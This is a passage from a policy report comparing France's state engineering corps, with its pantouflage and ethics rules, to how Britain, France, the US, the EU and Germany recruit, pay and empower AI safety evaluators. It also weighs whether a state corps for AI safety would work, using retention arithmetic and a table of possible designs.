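| Finance inspectorate | 184 | 49 | 27% | 6 |

The Mines corps has the highest share of members working in the private sector of any corps or service in the audit court's table, although the Ponts corps has more in number. The average for the state's senior corps is about 10%. These figures probably understate how many engineers ever leave, because people who resign are no longer members. The court also counts public bodies that compete in the market as private, so some of these engineers may still work for state-owned organisations.

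The table does not show where the engineers went. *Corps des Mines*, an encyclopedia article, describes how the usual destinations widened in the twentieth century from mining and railways to include steel, electricity, oil, chemicals, manufacturing and, to a lesser extent, finance. Most of the companies were French, and many engineers rose to run them. The corps advertises this in a recruiting leaflet from Mines Paris (2024), which says that corps engineers hold the highest positions in most large French companies and presents the head of the defence company Thales alongside the director general for energy and climate at the ministry. The leaflet adds that those who move to companies remain "citizen engineers" who work for the general interest, but a company might well pay them to put its own interests first.

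#### The rules

The *pantoufle* is a weak restraint on leaving state service. For Polytechnique graduates who entered a state corps, the audit court puts the maximum repayment at €22,298. The best-paid 1% of private employees earn more than €9,600 a month after deductions, so an engineer at that level could repay it in full with less than two and a half months' pay. Only two Ponts engineers owed the *pantoufle* in 2022. Most engineers who leave have probably served their required time, or take unpaid leave instead of resigning. Officials can spend up to ten years of their career on such leave, but must return to public service for at least 18 months after the first five years.

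Criminal law is stricter and bars officials, for three years after leaving a post, from working for, advising or investing in a company that they supervised, made contracts with or advised the government about in that post. The ban depends on the official's actual duties, so an engineer who inspected one chemicals company cannot join it during those three years but may be able to join its competitor.

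The Haute Autorité pour la transparence de la vie publique (HATVP), an independent ethics authority, also checks each move in advance for about 15,000 people in the most sensitive posts. Ministries check the rest. The HATVP considers whether the move could lead to a criminal offence, and then whether it could harm, or appear to harm, the independence or neutrality of the public service. It can approve the move, with or without conditions, or forbid it, and the ministry has to follow its decision. In *Délibération n° 2025-198 du 20 mai 2025* (2025), for example, the HATVP considered a head of department at the economy ministry who wanted to join a company that hosts public and private cybersecurity organisations on one site. It found no ethical risk and approved the move without conditions.

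The HATVP rarely refuses a move. In 2023 it forbade 7% of those it considered and attached conditions to 77%, usually that the official not approach their former department. These figures leave out people who gave up their plans after talking to an ethics adviser.

Enforcement of the conditions is the weakest point. The audit court found that authorities checked compliance haphazardly and very rarely punished anyone for violations. It recommended that the HATVP check compliance systematically and that all departing officials promise in writing to respect the conditions, as Mines engineers already do. The court criticised the system despite having some interest in it, since 30 of its own 400 members were working in the private sector.

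The Observatoire des multinationales, a campaign group, goes further and warns of private interests capturing public institutions. Its figures come from a sample of 528 people, which can show that such moves happen but shows how often less reliably than the court's count of whole corps. Neither source shows whether officials were lenient towards future employers while still in office. Such leniency may be the most serious risk, and a check when officials leave comes too late to prevent it.

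### What the state learns from companies

Movement between government and industry can also make the state more competent. The clearest example is the armaments corps, which since 2017 has placed about ten engineers a year outside the defence procurement agency, mainly in industry, for two or three years. They are supposed to learn skills the agency cannot teach them, and feedback suggests that they do. Unlike in ordinary pantouflage, the state decides what it wants to learn and expects the engineer to come back.

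Engineers who move on their own initiative sometimes come back too. About 45% of the Mines engineers who went to the private sector later returned to public work. They may know how companies estimate costs or hide problems, which is useful to an inspector. But the audit court found no surveys of why officials leave, and the return rate does not show whether those who returned became better regulators. The finance inspectorate calls the rule that forces people on leave to come back after five years a "major irritant" that could lead more people to resign.

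The state can also recruit people who already know an industry. A report from the Gouvernement (2022) proposed opening the engineering corps to people with seven years' experience in the private or public sector, and the 2025 decree set the requirement at six. These recruits bring recent knowledge without having neglected public duties to acquire it. They may also feel loyal to their former employers, so French rules can require them to stay out of any decision about those companies.

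A state that does its own research has less need for either route. Prussia could judge the dispute over steel quality only once it had its own testing laboratories, and the ASNR's researchers can test an operator's argument without having worked for EDF. At Malpasset, by contrast, the state engineers who managed the project relied on Coyne's private consultancy for knowledge of dams, so they could not easily question the design even though they were formally independent of the designer.

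### The licensed engineer in a company

An American licensed engineer who works for a company has divided loyalties too, being paid by the employer but bound by the licence to serve the public. The code of ethics of the National Society of Professional Engineers puts public safety first. If an employer overrules an engineer in a way that endangers life or property, the code requires the engineer to notify the employer and any other appropriate authority.

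A licensed engineer who seals dangerous drawings to please an employer could lose the licence, which is a good reason to refuse and one that is easy to explain to a manager. But the manager can still dismiss the engineer, and the licensing board cannot reinstate them. A French corps engineer, by contrast, can be removed from a post but keeps their grade, so they may lose influence by giving an unpopular opinion but will still have a livelihood.

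French engineers keep part of this protection when they move into industry. A Mines engineer on leave who objects to a company's actions can resign and return to the state. This makes it easier to speak up, although no board will punish an engineer who stays silent.

Most American engineers are protected neither by a licence nor by a government post they can return to. An engineer at one of the regulated utilities that Wyoming exempts from licensure, for instance, may have neither.

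## How do governments recruit and train AI safety experts today?

Governments have set up AI safety institutes, which test advanced AI systems and study their risks. They have staffed these institutes mostly with people who had already trained at universities, companies or other public bodies. The institutes recruit in similar ways but differ considerably in what they can require of AI companies. AI safety experts have no licence that could be revoked, and many of those in government lack the job security of a state engineering corps.

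### France's institute without employees

France opened the Institut national pour l'évaluation et la sécurité de l'intelligence artificielle (INESIA) on 31 January 2025, according to LNE (2025). INESIA's four members are LNE, the national measurement laboratory; ANSSI, the state's cybersecurity agency; Inria, the national computer science institute; and PEReN, a government team that analyses digital platforms for regulators.

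In Inria's *On the importance of a national AI strategy* (2025), Fabien Le Voyer, who directs Inria's AI programme, explains that the state set up INESIA without creating a new legal entity. INESIA therefore cannot hire anyone in its own name, and its work is done by researchers and engineers from its four members. ANSSI's *Retour sur la journée scientifique de l'INESIA* describes this arrangement but gives no headcount. A useful figure would have to count hours rather than people, because someone at Inria can split the week between INESIA and other research.

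INESIA draws on people employed on different terms. Inria's permanent researchers are civil servants who enter by concours, so they belong to a corps in the French legal sense, although it is a corps of researchers. ANSSI relies heavily on contract staff, and LNE employs its people under private law.

Engineers from the old technical corps are most visible as managers. Vincent Strubel, who heads ANSSI, belongs to the Mines corps, and Bruno Sportisse, who became head of Inria in 2018, belongs to the Ponts corps. But neither ANSSI nor LNE describes any INESIA posts as reserved for corps engineers. Staff lists for each project would show how many corps engineers do the testing, but the number is probably small, because a doctorate in machine learning prepares someone for this work more directly than the corps' training in law, finance and management.

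The work falls into four areas:

- how far AI models could help someone attack a computer system
- the risks of AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision
- how much sensitive knowledge of biology and chemistry the models give away
- how the models respond to competing narratives in public debate

INESIA also has a broader task than most AI safety institutes. Le Voyer says it will provide tests for all the systems that the European Union's AI Act regulates, including ordinary ones, and will support the French regulator. LNE brings the most experience of such testing, with more than 1,500 evaluations of AI systems over 15 years. INESIA's role is to supply methods and results to regulators, who make the decisions.

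INESIA published little at first. In November 2025, ten months after it opened, Cour des comptes' *La stratégie nationale pour l'intelligence artificielle* (2025) still listed it among the initiatives the government needed to put into practice. Boursorama's *La France avance ses pions dans la sécurité de l'IA* (2026) reports that the institute published its first work on 7 December 2026. The same day, ANSSI, Inria and PEReN released a technical report on testing AI for cybersecurity. INESIA's aims for 2027 include developing "sovereign" skills in adversarial methods, meaning deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave. This suggests that the state has fewer people with those skills than it wants.

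Research funding has been easier to find than permanent posts. Inria has a €13.5 million programme to evaluate the safety and reliability of AI, according to LaLIST's *Billet : Lancement du programme Évaluation de l’IA* (2026). But La Lettre's *Cyber : le compte-gouttes des créations de postes* (2026) describes a government struggling to reinforce the state's cyber services after a series of serious intrusions. ANSSI is in heavy demand to assess systems that contain AI. In August 2026 it invited bids for an outside review of its approach to future evaluations, according to La Lettre's *L'Anssi cherche un prestataire pour expertiser sa méthode* (2026). The agency may be short of expertise, but an outside review also guards against the kind of shared error that passed every check at Bouzey.

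INESIA's supervisors have mixed duties. The general secretariat for defence and national security (SGDSN), which answers to the prime minister, steers it jointly with the Direction générale des entreprises (DGE), the economy ministry's department for business. Inria leads its research programme and also coordinates the research side of the national strategy to promote AI. France's nuclear experts were in a similar position when they worked inside the CEA. Karteek Alahari, a deputy scientific director at Inria, calls Inria a neutral actor because it is a public research institute, but it also creates companies and has an interest in the success of French AI. However, the leading models come from the United States and China, so INESIA will often test systems in which the French state has no stake.

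### The UK AI Security Institute

British testers work directly for the AI Security Institute, a directorate of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. The institute grew out of a taskforce that the government set up in 2023, and it was called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025. In October 2026 the government promised it another £120 million for testing, research and technical standards, according to HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026). The institute put its earlier budget at £66 million a year.

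The department pays technical staff more than ordinary civil servants. The institute's advertisements for researchers in 2024 and 2025 offered between £65,000 and £145,000 a year, including a technical allowance on top of the normal salary. This is high for a British official but well below what a leading AI company can offer. The institute had more than 100 technical staff by 2025. Comparing how long its staff stay with how long researchers stay at the companies would show whether the allowance is large enough.

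Several of the AI Security Institute's leaders learned the field at AI companies. Geoffrey Irving, the chief scientist, came from Google DeepMind and had worked at OpenAI. Jade Leung, previously at OpenAI, was the institute's chief technology officer. In September 2026 she became its vice-chair and security adviser to the government's AI Taskforce, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026). These moves are the reverse of pantouflage, in which French officials leave the state for private companies. The recruits know how the companies build and test their models, which few career officials do, but they may also have kept friends and habits of thought from their former employers.

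Because the institute is part of a ministry, it can put its views to the government from inside. On 30 November 2026 it published *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026), by its two directors, de Zoete and Burnikell. But ministers control its budget and can change its priorities, as they did when they renamed it. It has neither the separate legal status of France's nuclear regulator nor commissioners with fixed terms.

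The UK's AI Security Institute has no statutory power to make a company hand over a model. It relies on agreements under which companies have let it test some models before release. In late 2024, for example, it and its American counterpart jointly tested new versions of Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's o1. A company that disliked the results could stop cooperating, although having to explain why might embarrass it.

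The institute needs no permission or legal powers to test open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. It compared the cyber skills of two recent ones, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, with those of closed models. They performed about as well as the leading closed models of four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025, the gap had been six to ten months. Knowing the gap helps a government estimate how long it has to prepare for a new capability.

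Beyond testing, the institute has a research agreement with Google DeepMind. The October package also included £100 million for a separate AI Biosecurity Lab, which OpenAI and Anthropic will support with up to £200 million in credits for using their models. At the companies' own prices, the credits could be worth twice the public investment. They may make the lab's work possible, but relying on them would leave the lab less free to criticise the companies.

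### The United States, the European Union and Germany

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, which develops measurements and standards but does not regulate. The Biden administration founded it in 2023 as the US AI Safety Institute, and the Trump administration renamed it in June 2025. It evaluates models for risks such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, and is the AI industry's main government contact for testing. Like the British institute, it relies on voluntary agreements, such as those OpenAI and Anthropic made in August 2024 to give it access to major new models before and after release.

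Congress set aside up to $10 million for the American institute in 2024, a small fraction of the British institute's budget. It too recruited established specialists. Its first head of AI safety, Paul Christiano, had led a research team at OpenAI and founded the nonprofit Alignment Research Center. The institute's first director, Elizabeth Kelly, left in February 2025, soon after the change of president, whereas a corps engineer would have kept their grade through such a change.

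The European Union has given its experts much stronger legal backing. The AI Office opened in 2024 as part of the European Commission, which planned for more than 140 staff, including technology specialists, lawyers and economists. The Commission advertised many of the technical jobs as contract posts, which EU staff rules normally limit to six years, so an expert could have to leave just as they were becoming most useful.

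Under the AI Act, the Commission can do the following to providers of general-purpose AI models, such as those behind chatbots:

1. It can demand documents and information.
2. If these are not enough, it can evaluate the model itself, and can require access to it, including to its source code.
3. It can require the provider to reduce a serious risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model.
4. It can fine the provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

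The Act allowed the Commission to use these powers from 2 August 2026. It also provides for a scientific panel of independent experts, who can alert the AI Office to a dangerous model, and lets the Commission appoint outside experts to evaluate models. The EU therefore does not need to employ every expert it relies on. The Commission still makes the decision, and a company can challenge a fine in the EU's courts.

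Germany divides AI safety work among existing agencies. Under a bill that the federal cabinet approved in February 2026, the main authority for the AI Act is the Bundesnetzagentur, which already regulates energy, telecommunications and railways. It deals mostly with AI products on the German market, since the Act leaves general-purpose models to the European Commission. The Bundesamt für Sicherheit in der Informationstechnik (BSI), the federal cybersecurity office, works on the security of AI systems. The German Aerospace Center, a publicly funded research body, has an institute for AI safety.

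### Hiring experts and training them

Germany has the clearest route from state schooling into work related to AI safety, although it leads to cybersecurity rather than AI safety itself. The federal administration's college runs a three-year course in digital administration and cybersecurity, and agencies such as the Federal Office for Information Security (BSI) employ the students while they study. The federal technical traineeship has no computing branch.

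In France, ANSSI has a training centre that teaches cybersecurity to public officials. The state also pays for much of the university training in AI, but people who train at public expense have no obligation to the state unless they join a corps or accept a similar commitment. The Cour des comptes, the national audit court, counts more than 4,000 French researchers in the field. It wants the government to forecast how many permanent staff public research and teaching in AI will need, and to study how to make the jobs more attractive. It also wants universities and institutes to receive funding for several years at a time instead of competing project by project. Multi-year funding would matter for INESIA because its members can hardly offer young researchers a career on funding that may run out.

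The British package includes a centre in Manchester to develop AI talent. The centre may enlarge the AI Security Institute's pool of candidates, but AI companies recruit from the same pool and can pay more. A government that wants to keep the people it trains has to ask for something in return, as France does with its corps students.

The main American example is CyberCorps: Scholarship for Service, which the National Science Foundation has funded since the early 2000s. It pays university fees for up to three years, plus a yearly stipend of $27,000 for undergraduates and $37,000 for graduate students. Recipients must then work in cybersecurity for a government body for as long as they held the scholarship. If they don't, the scholarship becomes a loan. Universities choose and teach the students, so the government gets trained people without running a school.

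CyberCorps has produced several thousand graduates, most of whom went into government jobs. A federal hiring freeze and job cuts exposed its weakness in 2025, when many graduates could not find the posts they had promised to take and faced repaying the money even though they were willing to serve. A French student engineer faces much less of this risk, because the corps has a place for each student who qualifies. The National Science Foundation has since redesigned the programme as CyberAICorps, for students who combine cybersecurity with AI.

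A more ambitious American plan resembled the École polytechnique. In its final report of March 2021, the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, an advisory body created by Congress, proposed a US Digital Service Academy, a university modelled on the military academies. Students would study digital subjects without paying tuition, and graduates would owe five years of civilian government service. It remains a proposal. A new university needs years to hire teachers, win accreditation and produce its first graduates, whereas Congress can expand a scholarship within a year or two.

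The US Tech Force, which the Office of Personnel Management launched in December 2025, skips education altogether. It aimed to hire about 1,000 technologists, mostly early in their careers, for two-year terms in federal agencies at roughly $150,000 to $200,000 a year. Technology companies agreed to consider them for jobs afterwards and to let some of their managers take leave to serve. The recruits work on software, data and AI across the government, so few are likely to test advanced models for danger. The first recruits will finish in 2028, when it will be clearer how many want to stay.

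| Scheme | What the state offers | What the recruit owes | Stage reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| French technical corps | Paid schooling | Eight years of state service | Recruited in 2026 |
| CyberCorps | Up to three years' fees and a stipend | Government work for as long as the scholarship lasted | Redesigned to include AI |
| US Digital Service Academy | A free degree | Five years of government service | Proposed in 2021 |
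| US Tech Force | A high salary for an official | A two-year term | Launched in December 2025 |

The Tech Force explicitly treats government work as a stage in a private career, since the companies have promised to consider its recruits. This probably attracts people who would never join a corps. It also means an official may be hoping for a job with a company whose products the agency buys or examines. Critics of pantouflage have a similar worry about French inspectors.

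### Evaluators inside the companies

AI companies have also begun to let outsiders work inside them. In October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had given six people from METR the kind of access its employees have. Anthropic compared them to the examiners who work permanently inside large banks. The company cannot veto the group's reports, but it can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

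The comparison is accurate about where the evaluators work but overstates their authority. An American bank examiner works for a public regulator, which has a legal right to be in the bank and can order it to change its practices. METR is at Anthropic by invitation and cannot order the company to change anything. However, METR can publish its findings, while examiners' reports on individual banks are normally confidential. Customers, governments and other researchers can therefore read what METR found and put pressure on the company.

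OpenAI followed in November with agreements for four embedded assessors: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire (*Our first phase of embedded assessments*). Each works within a scope agreed with OpenAI and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for a delay. The scope may matter more than the redactions, because assessors can't report a problem in a part of the company they never see. Each organisation may notice what the others miss, but four is a small number to examine the whole industry, and METR works at both companies.

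The third arrangement has some government pressure behind it. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026, Reuters reported that month in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. The deadline implements voluntary commitments that companies signed with President Trump in September. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are not due until 31 January 2027, so companies may have to choose auditors before they know exactly what the auditors will check.

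A company that hires its own auditor can look for a lenient one. A French developer can do the same when choosing a technical controller, but French controllers are restrained by state approval and shared liability, and the company's auditor is subject to neither. The American commitments are voluntary, so a company would choose a strict auditor mainly to protect its reputation, and also because the government might impose something tougher if the audits prove worthless.

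### Who trains, pays and overrules the experts

| Group | Who trains them | Who employs them | Where the money comes from | Who can overrule them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INESIA's researchers and engineers | Mostly universities and engineering schools | ANSSI, Inria, LNE or PEReN | Mainly the French state | Their own institution; SGDSN and DGE set the joint direction |
| UK AI Security Institute | Universities and AI companies | The science and technology department | The British government | Ministers |
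| CAISI | Universities and AI companies | The US Department of Commerce | Congress | The commerce secretary |
| EU AI Office | Universities and earlier employers | The European Commission | The EU budget | The Commission; EU courts can annul its decisions |
| German agencies | Universities and, for some staff, the federal college | The Bundesnetzagentur, the BSI and others | Mainly the federal budget | Senior officials and, in legal disputes, the courts |
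| CyberCorps graduates | Universities, at federal expense | Mostly federal agencies | The employing agency | Their superiors |
| US Tech Force | Universities and earlier employers | Federal agencies | The federal government | Their superiors |
| METR staff at Anthropic | Universities and earlier employers | METR | METR, largely from donations | Anthropic can require redactions and decides what to change |
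| OpenAI's embedded assessors | Universities and earlier employers | Four outside organisations | Those organisations pay the salaries | OpenAI can redact, ask for delay and decide what to change |
| Outside auditors | Their own firms and earlier employers | Audit firms | The company under audit | The company decides what to change |

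## Would a state corps suit AI safety work?

A government that copied the French corps for AI safety would have to set up five things:

1. a yearly competition for a fixed number of places, for example 50
2. up to two years of paid training in how to test AI systems, with some law and administration
3. a promise to work for the state for several years afterwards (eight in France) or repay part of the cost
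4. a grade that members keep when ministers or posts change, with promotion to senior technical jobs
5. legal authority to examine AI models and the safety practices of the companies that make them

In France, the authority to inspect comes from laws other than a corps's statute, so a government could create a corps without that authority or give the authority to people outside any corps.

Nobody appears to have proposed a complete state corps for AI safety. The closest proposal is *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, by Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy. Nguyen was chief AI officer of the National Security Agency, and Tabassi was chief AI adviser at the federal standards institute. They want the testing of AI models to become a profession, with stable careers, scholarships that require graduates to work in public service, and rules on conflicts of interest. But they would give the testing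 to independent institutions, such as the research organisation RAND, rather than to civil servants.

*Technical Talent in Government*, a chapter of the 2021 report by the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, proposes careers closer to the French model. Departments would create Digital Corps, inspired by the US Army's Medical Corps, to recruit, train and promote their own specialists. These specialists would mainly build and buy technology for the government's own use.

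Other American schemes resemble a corps mostly in name. According to Johnivan (2025), in *Trump’s New Tech Force to Consist of ‘Elite Corps of Engineers’*, the Tech Force has a similar purpose to the Digital Corps, but its recruits serve for only two years. Recruits to the Pentagon's "War Force" also serve for two years (Tucker, 2026, *Pentagon recruiting new tech talent for AI implementation*). In September 2026 President Trump suggested an "AI Force" comparable to the Space Force, but he offered few details of its mission or authority (Graham, 2026, *Trump wants an ‘AI Force.’ What would that actually look like?*).

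The case for an AI safety corps is therefore an inference from the history of engineers, and it depends on how closely AI safety work resembles engineering.

### What a school could teach

An examination needs questions with agreed answers, and AI safety has few. Nguyen and colleagues write that there is "no settled science" of assessing the most advanced models. Models soon score near the top of each new test, evaluators often leave out how uncertain their results are, and a certificate can be out of date as soon as the company changes the model. Nuclear inspectors can estimate how often a reactor core is likely to be damaged. *Dedicated continuous supervision of AI companies*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, points out that AI has no such agreed measure.

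The field also changes much faster than a school does, so a syllabus that a ministry revised every few years would have little chance of keeping up. A student who started a two-year course in September 2027 would finish in 2029 and owe service until 2037. ARI's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (2026), a plan for federal regulation from an American advocacy group, warns that companies' automation of their own research could make progress too fast for any fixed cycle of review. ARI would require companies to report on this automation every quarter, and within four business days of any major change.

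Perronet's school trained bridge engineers for more than seventy years before Navier laid the foundation for a theory of the strength of materials. An AI school could likewise start without a settled theory and concentrate on subjects that change slowly, such as statistics, experimental design, machine learning, computer security and the law of inspection. The entrance competition could test mathematics and programming, much as the École polytechnique tested general scientific ability.

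This answers the objection for the entrance examination and the basic course, but not for a final diploma. No one can yet tell whether a model is safe, so a diploma could not truthfully certify that its holder can. It could also give an unproven method official standing, as happened in French dam design at Bouzey. A bridge engineer's knowledge stayed useful for decades, whereas an AI tester would have to retrain every year or two, and the corps would have to pay for that time.

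### Work to learn on

Perronet's students learned by mapping the king's roads and working on his bridges, but no government has an equivalent stock of advanced AI models. Tech Policy Press' *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models* says that nearly 80% of the world's AI computing power is privately owned, and that most of the researchers who can evaluate the leading models work for the companies that build them.

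Recruits who have nothing useful to do will leave. GAO's *Digital Services* (2021), a report by the audit office of the US Congress, summarises a discussion among federal technology leaders. One of them described an agency that hired civil servants for AI jobs before it had the computer systems and projects they needed. Most of those hires left because they had too little relevant work. NSCAI likewise considers pay a smaller obstacle than the belief, often correct, that specialists in government cannot do meaningful work with modern tools.

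Testing is real work, however, and trainees could practise on models that anyone can download. A state can also create a laboratory for its staff to work in. *Tony Blair Institute AI safety work*, a post about a British policy proposal, describes "Sentinel", a national laboratory that would research and test safe AI and advise a regulator. The reason it gives is that controlling AI will probably remain a research problem, so regulators and researchers need to work unusually closely together.

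The United States already has a possible home for such work in the Department of Energy's national laboratories. LawAI's *Building AI surge capacity* (2025), a study of how the government could find AI experts in a crisis, reports that the laboratories have one of the world's most powerful supercomputers and access to some OpenAI models. One interviewee thought the laboratories had more expertise than outsiders realise.

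A laboratory could give a corps enough practical work to make its training worthwhile, provided the government has the computers and projects ready before the first recruits arrive. It would not fully replace experience of building the most advanced models, which only the companies have.

### Keeping people

The most obvious objection to a corps is pay. The best-paid AI researchers earn seven or even eight figures a year in dollars, according to LawAI, while US federal salaries stop at six. Senior government jobs in other countries also pay far less than these researchers earn. In July 2026, the British Cabinet Office offered up to £163,000 for a director to promote AI across departments, according to Civil Service World's *Cabinet Office offers up to £163k for AI innovation director* (2026). *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) cites a figure of less than 1% for the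 share of new American AI PhDs who go into government.

Some people accept lower pay for public work. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) favours private oversight of AI but concedes that the British and American institutes have "staffed themselves ably". The title of FAS's *From 3,700 Applicants We Announce the 2026 AI Safety Fellows* gives an idea of how many people are interested in AI safety policy. Applying for a fellowship is a much smaller commitment than promising eight years of service, and many of the applicants may lack the technical skill to test a model. Still, a competition for 50 places would probably attract enough candidates.

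A corps also recruits people at the start of their careers, when paid training is worth most to them and few companies are offering them very high pay. Keeping them later is harder. A researcher on €1 million a year would earn enough in about eight days to cover the largest repayment under the French *pantoufle*, and a company that wanted a particular corps member could easily pay it. A much larger repayment would retain people better, but it would also put off good candidates, especially those without family money.

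France has strong technical corps, but it still has to work to keep technical staff. DINUM's *Le Parcours Interministériel Numérique (PINUM)* (2025) describes a scheme that helps officials with digital skills, including engineers from the technical corps, find their next post in another ministry. One of the scheme's stated aims is to keep them in the state's digital workforce.

The state can break its side of the bargain too, as it did with CyberCorps students in 2025. Route Fifty's *CyberCorps talent pipeline buckles under Trump hiring freezes* (2025) reports that NASA, the health department and a defence agency withdrew job offers from February onwards. Graduates normally have 18 months to find a qualifying job, and the personnel office later promised them more time, according to CyberScoop. Despite its name, the Department of Homeland Security's AI Corps offered little more protection.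 LawAI found that it hired about 50 people in 2024 and that a number of them then resigned or accepted the new administration's offer to leave. A protected grade is meant to prevent such losses, but it works only if later governments respect it.

Nationality rules shrink the pool of recruits further. Most people in the United States with doctorates in AI were born abroad, and only citizens can get the security clearances that some of the work requires. An American corps that admitted only people who could get clearance would exclude much of the country's AI talent.

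### How fast a corps would grow

Suppose a corps recruits *R* people a year, and a fixed share *q* of its staff leaves each year. The number of staff after the intake of year *t* is then what remains of the previous year's staff plus the new recruits:

*N*(*t*) = (1 − *q*) × *N*(*t* − 1) + *R*

Starting from nobody, this works out as:

*N*(*t*) = *R* × [1 − (1 − *q*)^*t*] / *q*

A corps that recruits *R* people a year and loses a fraction *q* of its members each year stops growing at *R*/*q* members, when as many people leave as join. With 50 recruits a year, the limit is 500 members if 10% leave each year and 200 if 25% leave.

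| Staff after | Nobody leaves | 10% leave each year | 25% leave each year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| 2 years | 100 | 95 | 88 |
| 5 years | 250 | 205 | 153 |
| 10 years | 500 | 326 | 189 |
| 20 years | 1,000 | 439 | 199 |
| Limit | None | 500 | 200 |

These figures are only an illustration, but they show how slowly a corps grows. If 10% leave each year, the corps would take 22 years to reach nine-tenths of its final size. Many of its staff in the early years would also still be students. If training lasts two years, only about 110 of the 205 people in the corps in its fifth year would have finished it, or 65 of the 153 if a quarter leave each year.

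In 2014, the US Federal Reserve had teams of 15 to 20 people for each of the eight largest bank groups, according to *Dedicated continuous supervision of AI companies*. The essay counts three to six American companies at the frontier of AI. Teams of the same size for six companies would require 90 to 120 people. After five years, the corps with low turnover could just about provide them from its trained staff, while the corps with high turnover could cover only three or four companies.

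Recruitment matters more than retention at first. A government that wanted 200 people within two years would need to recruit about 105 a year, even if only 10% left each year. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) gives an idea of the demand. It describes a proposal for the European Union's AI Office to have 100 people in its safety unit and 200 working on the AI Act in all. A corps with 50 recruits a year would take about five years to reach 200.

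Retention matters more for experience. Once the corps has reached its limit, people with at least five years' service would make up 59% of its staff (about 295 people) if 10% leave each year, but only 24% (about 47 people) if 25% leave.

Assuming that people leave at a constant rate is a simplification. If recruits promised to serve eight years, few would leave at first, so the corps might have close to 250 people after five years. After eight years, it could lose many of its first recruits at once, just when they were most useful to a company.

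AI could also reduce the number of people a corps needs. Models can write test questions, run them on another model and grade the answers. FINRA, the industry-funded body that oversees American stockbrokers, already uses computers to scan reports of every trade in US securities because people could not read them all. An AI inspectorate could monitor a company's safety data in a similar way.

People would still have to decide what to test and whether to believe the result. ARI proposes checking whether the person in charge of a company's automated research receives too much output, too quickly, to assess it properly. The same check would suit a state's own testers. Inspectors who all rely on the same model to grade answers may also miss the same problem, and if that model comes from the company under examination, the inspection is hardly independent.

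Automation probably strengthens the case for a small, highly skilled staff over a large one. It also makes an eight-year commitment harder to justify, because nobody can say which testing jobs will still need people in 2035.

### Seeing inside the companies

Even a well-trained state corps would be of limited use for AI safety if companies could refuse its members access. The eighteenth-century road engineer could inspect a bridge because the king owned it. In the United States, AI companies generally decide what outsiders may see, under confidentiality agreements that Nguyen and colleagues say they negotiate one release at a time.

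*Dedicated continuous supervision of AI companies* explains that bank supervisors can demand almost any document, attend internal meetings and question staff. Wills, a legal scholar whose work the essay summarises, would also let AI supervisors delay or prohibit a model's release, or order changes to the model. Useful evidence for AI supervisors could include records of a model's reasoning and versions of the model without the usual safeguards. The essay argues that the worst dangers may arise before release, when a company uses its newest model for its own research, so an inspection at release would come too late.

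A legislature could give these powers of access to any public body, with or without a corps. A corps would need them to succeed, but they are not a reason to create one. A corps does help a little once inspectors have access, because an inspector with a protected grade can ask unwelcome questions without risking their livelihood.

A government that has powers but too few experts to use them is not much better off. ARI wrote in August 2026 that the Trump administration was regularly blocking the release of advanced models based on criteria it had not specified. Without stated criteria, companies don't know what they have to fix, and the public can't judge whether the government stopped the right models. ARI proposes published standards instead, with emergency orders that lapse after 72 hours unless the government asks a court to extend them.

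Access also creates a security problem. Nguyen and colleagues warn that a body with early access to every leading company's models would be among the world's most attractive targets for spies. Inspectors could reduce the risk by running the most sensitive tests on each company's premises, so that no copy of the model leaves the building.

### Enough disagreement

Some supporters of a state academy like the idea partly because its graduates would share an outlook. Mignon Clyburn, a member of the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, argued that existing scholarships would not create a "common set of ideas" or a professional culture, MeriTalk reported. Graduates of an academy would work together more easily and be harder for a company to divide. But France's state engineers also had a common set of ideas, and this did not prevent the Bouzey dam from failing. An article on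 the defence website War on the Rocks supports the academy but warns that it could become inward-looking and judge its success by its own measures.

AI safety experts who never attended a state school may not have much more varied opinions than corps members. Many of them have worked at the same few companies, and *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) cites research on how the expertise that firms offer regulators is tied to the firms' own interests. A corps would replace one source of shared opinion with another, but this could still be an improvement if its members' opinions differed from the companies'.

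Wills has collected remedies from banking and nuclear regulation. Some of them protect mainly against supervisors becoming too friendly with a company:

- supervisors move to a different company at least every five years
- they wait several years before taking a job with a company they supervised

Others would also help to catch shared errors:

- supervisors examine the same issue at several companies at once
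- overlapping agencies supervise the same company, or outside organisations review the supervisors' work
- the agency hires people with different intellectual backgrounds
- someone has the job of arguing against the majority

Outside review is probably the most useful for AI, because an official critic from the same school may share the assumptions they are supposed to challenge. Outsiders could repeat a sample of the corps's tests with their own methods, including on models the public can download. The corps could also publish its members' dissenting opinions, with sensitive details removed. *Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing* (2026) considers it feasible to concentrate expertise in a public body, citing the AI safety institutes, but argues that doing so without transparency creates another kind of opacity. This happened in France when nuclear experts wrote critical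 reports that outsiders could not read.

Rotation takes people away from a company just as they begin to understand it, and overlapping agencies need more experts, who are already scarce. A corps of 110 trained people could not do everything on Wills's list.

### Four ways to organise the work

A full corps is one of several designs a government could choose. The times in the table are rough estimates.

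| Design | Problem it solves best | Main weakness | When it would start to help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full corps | Loss of experience, and officials who depend on a future company job | Slow growth and shared schooling | After about five years |
| Small state core with delegated inspectors | More models and companies than the state can examine itself | Needs private inspectors, who are still scarce | After about two years for the core |
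| Mid-career secondment | Out-of-date knowledge | Conflicts of interest and short stays | Within weeks, if members already have clearance |
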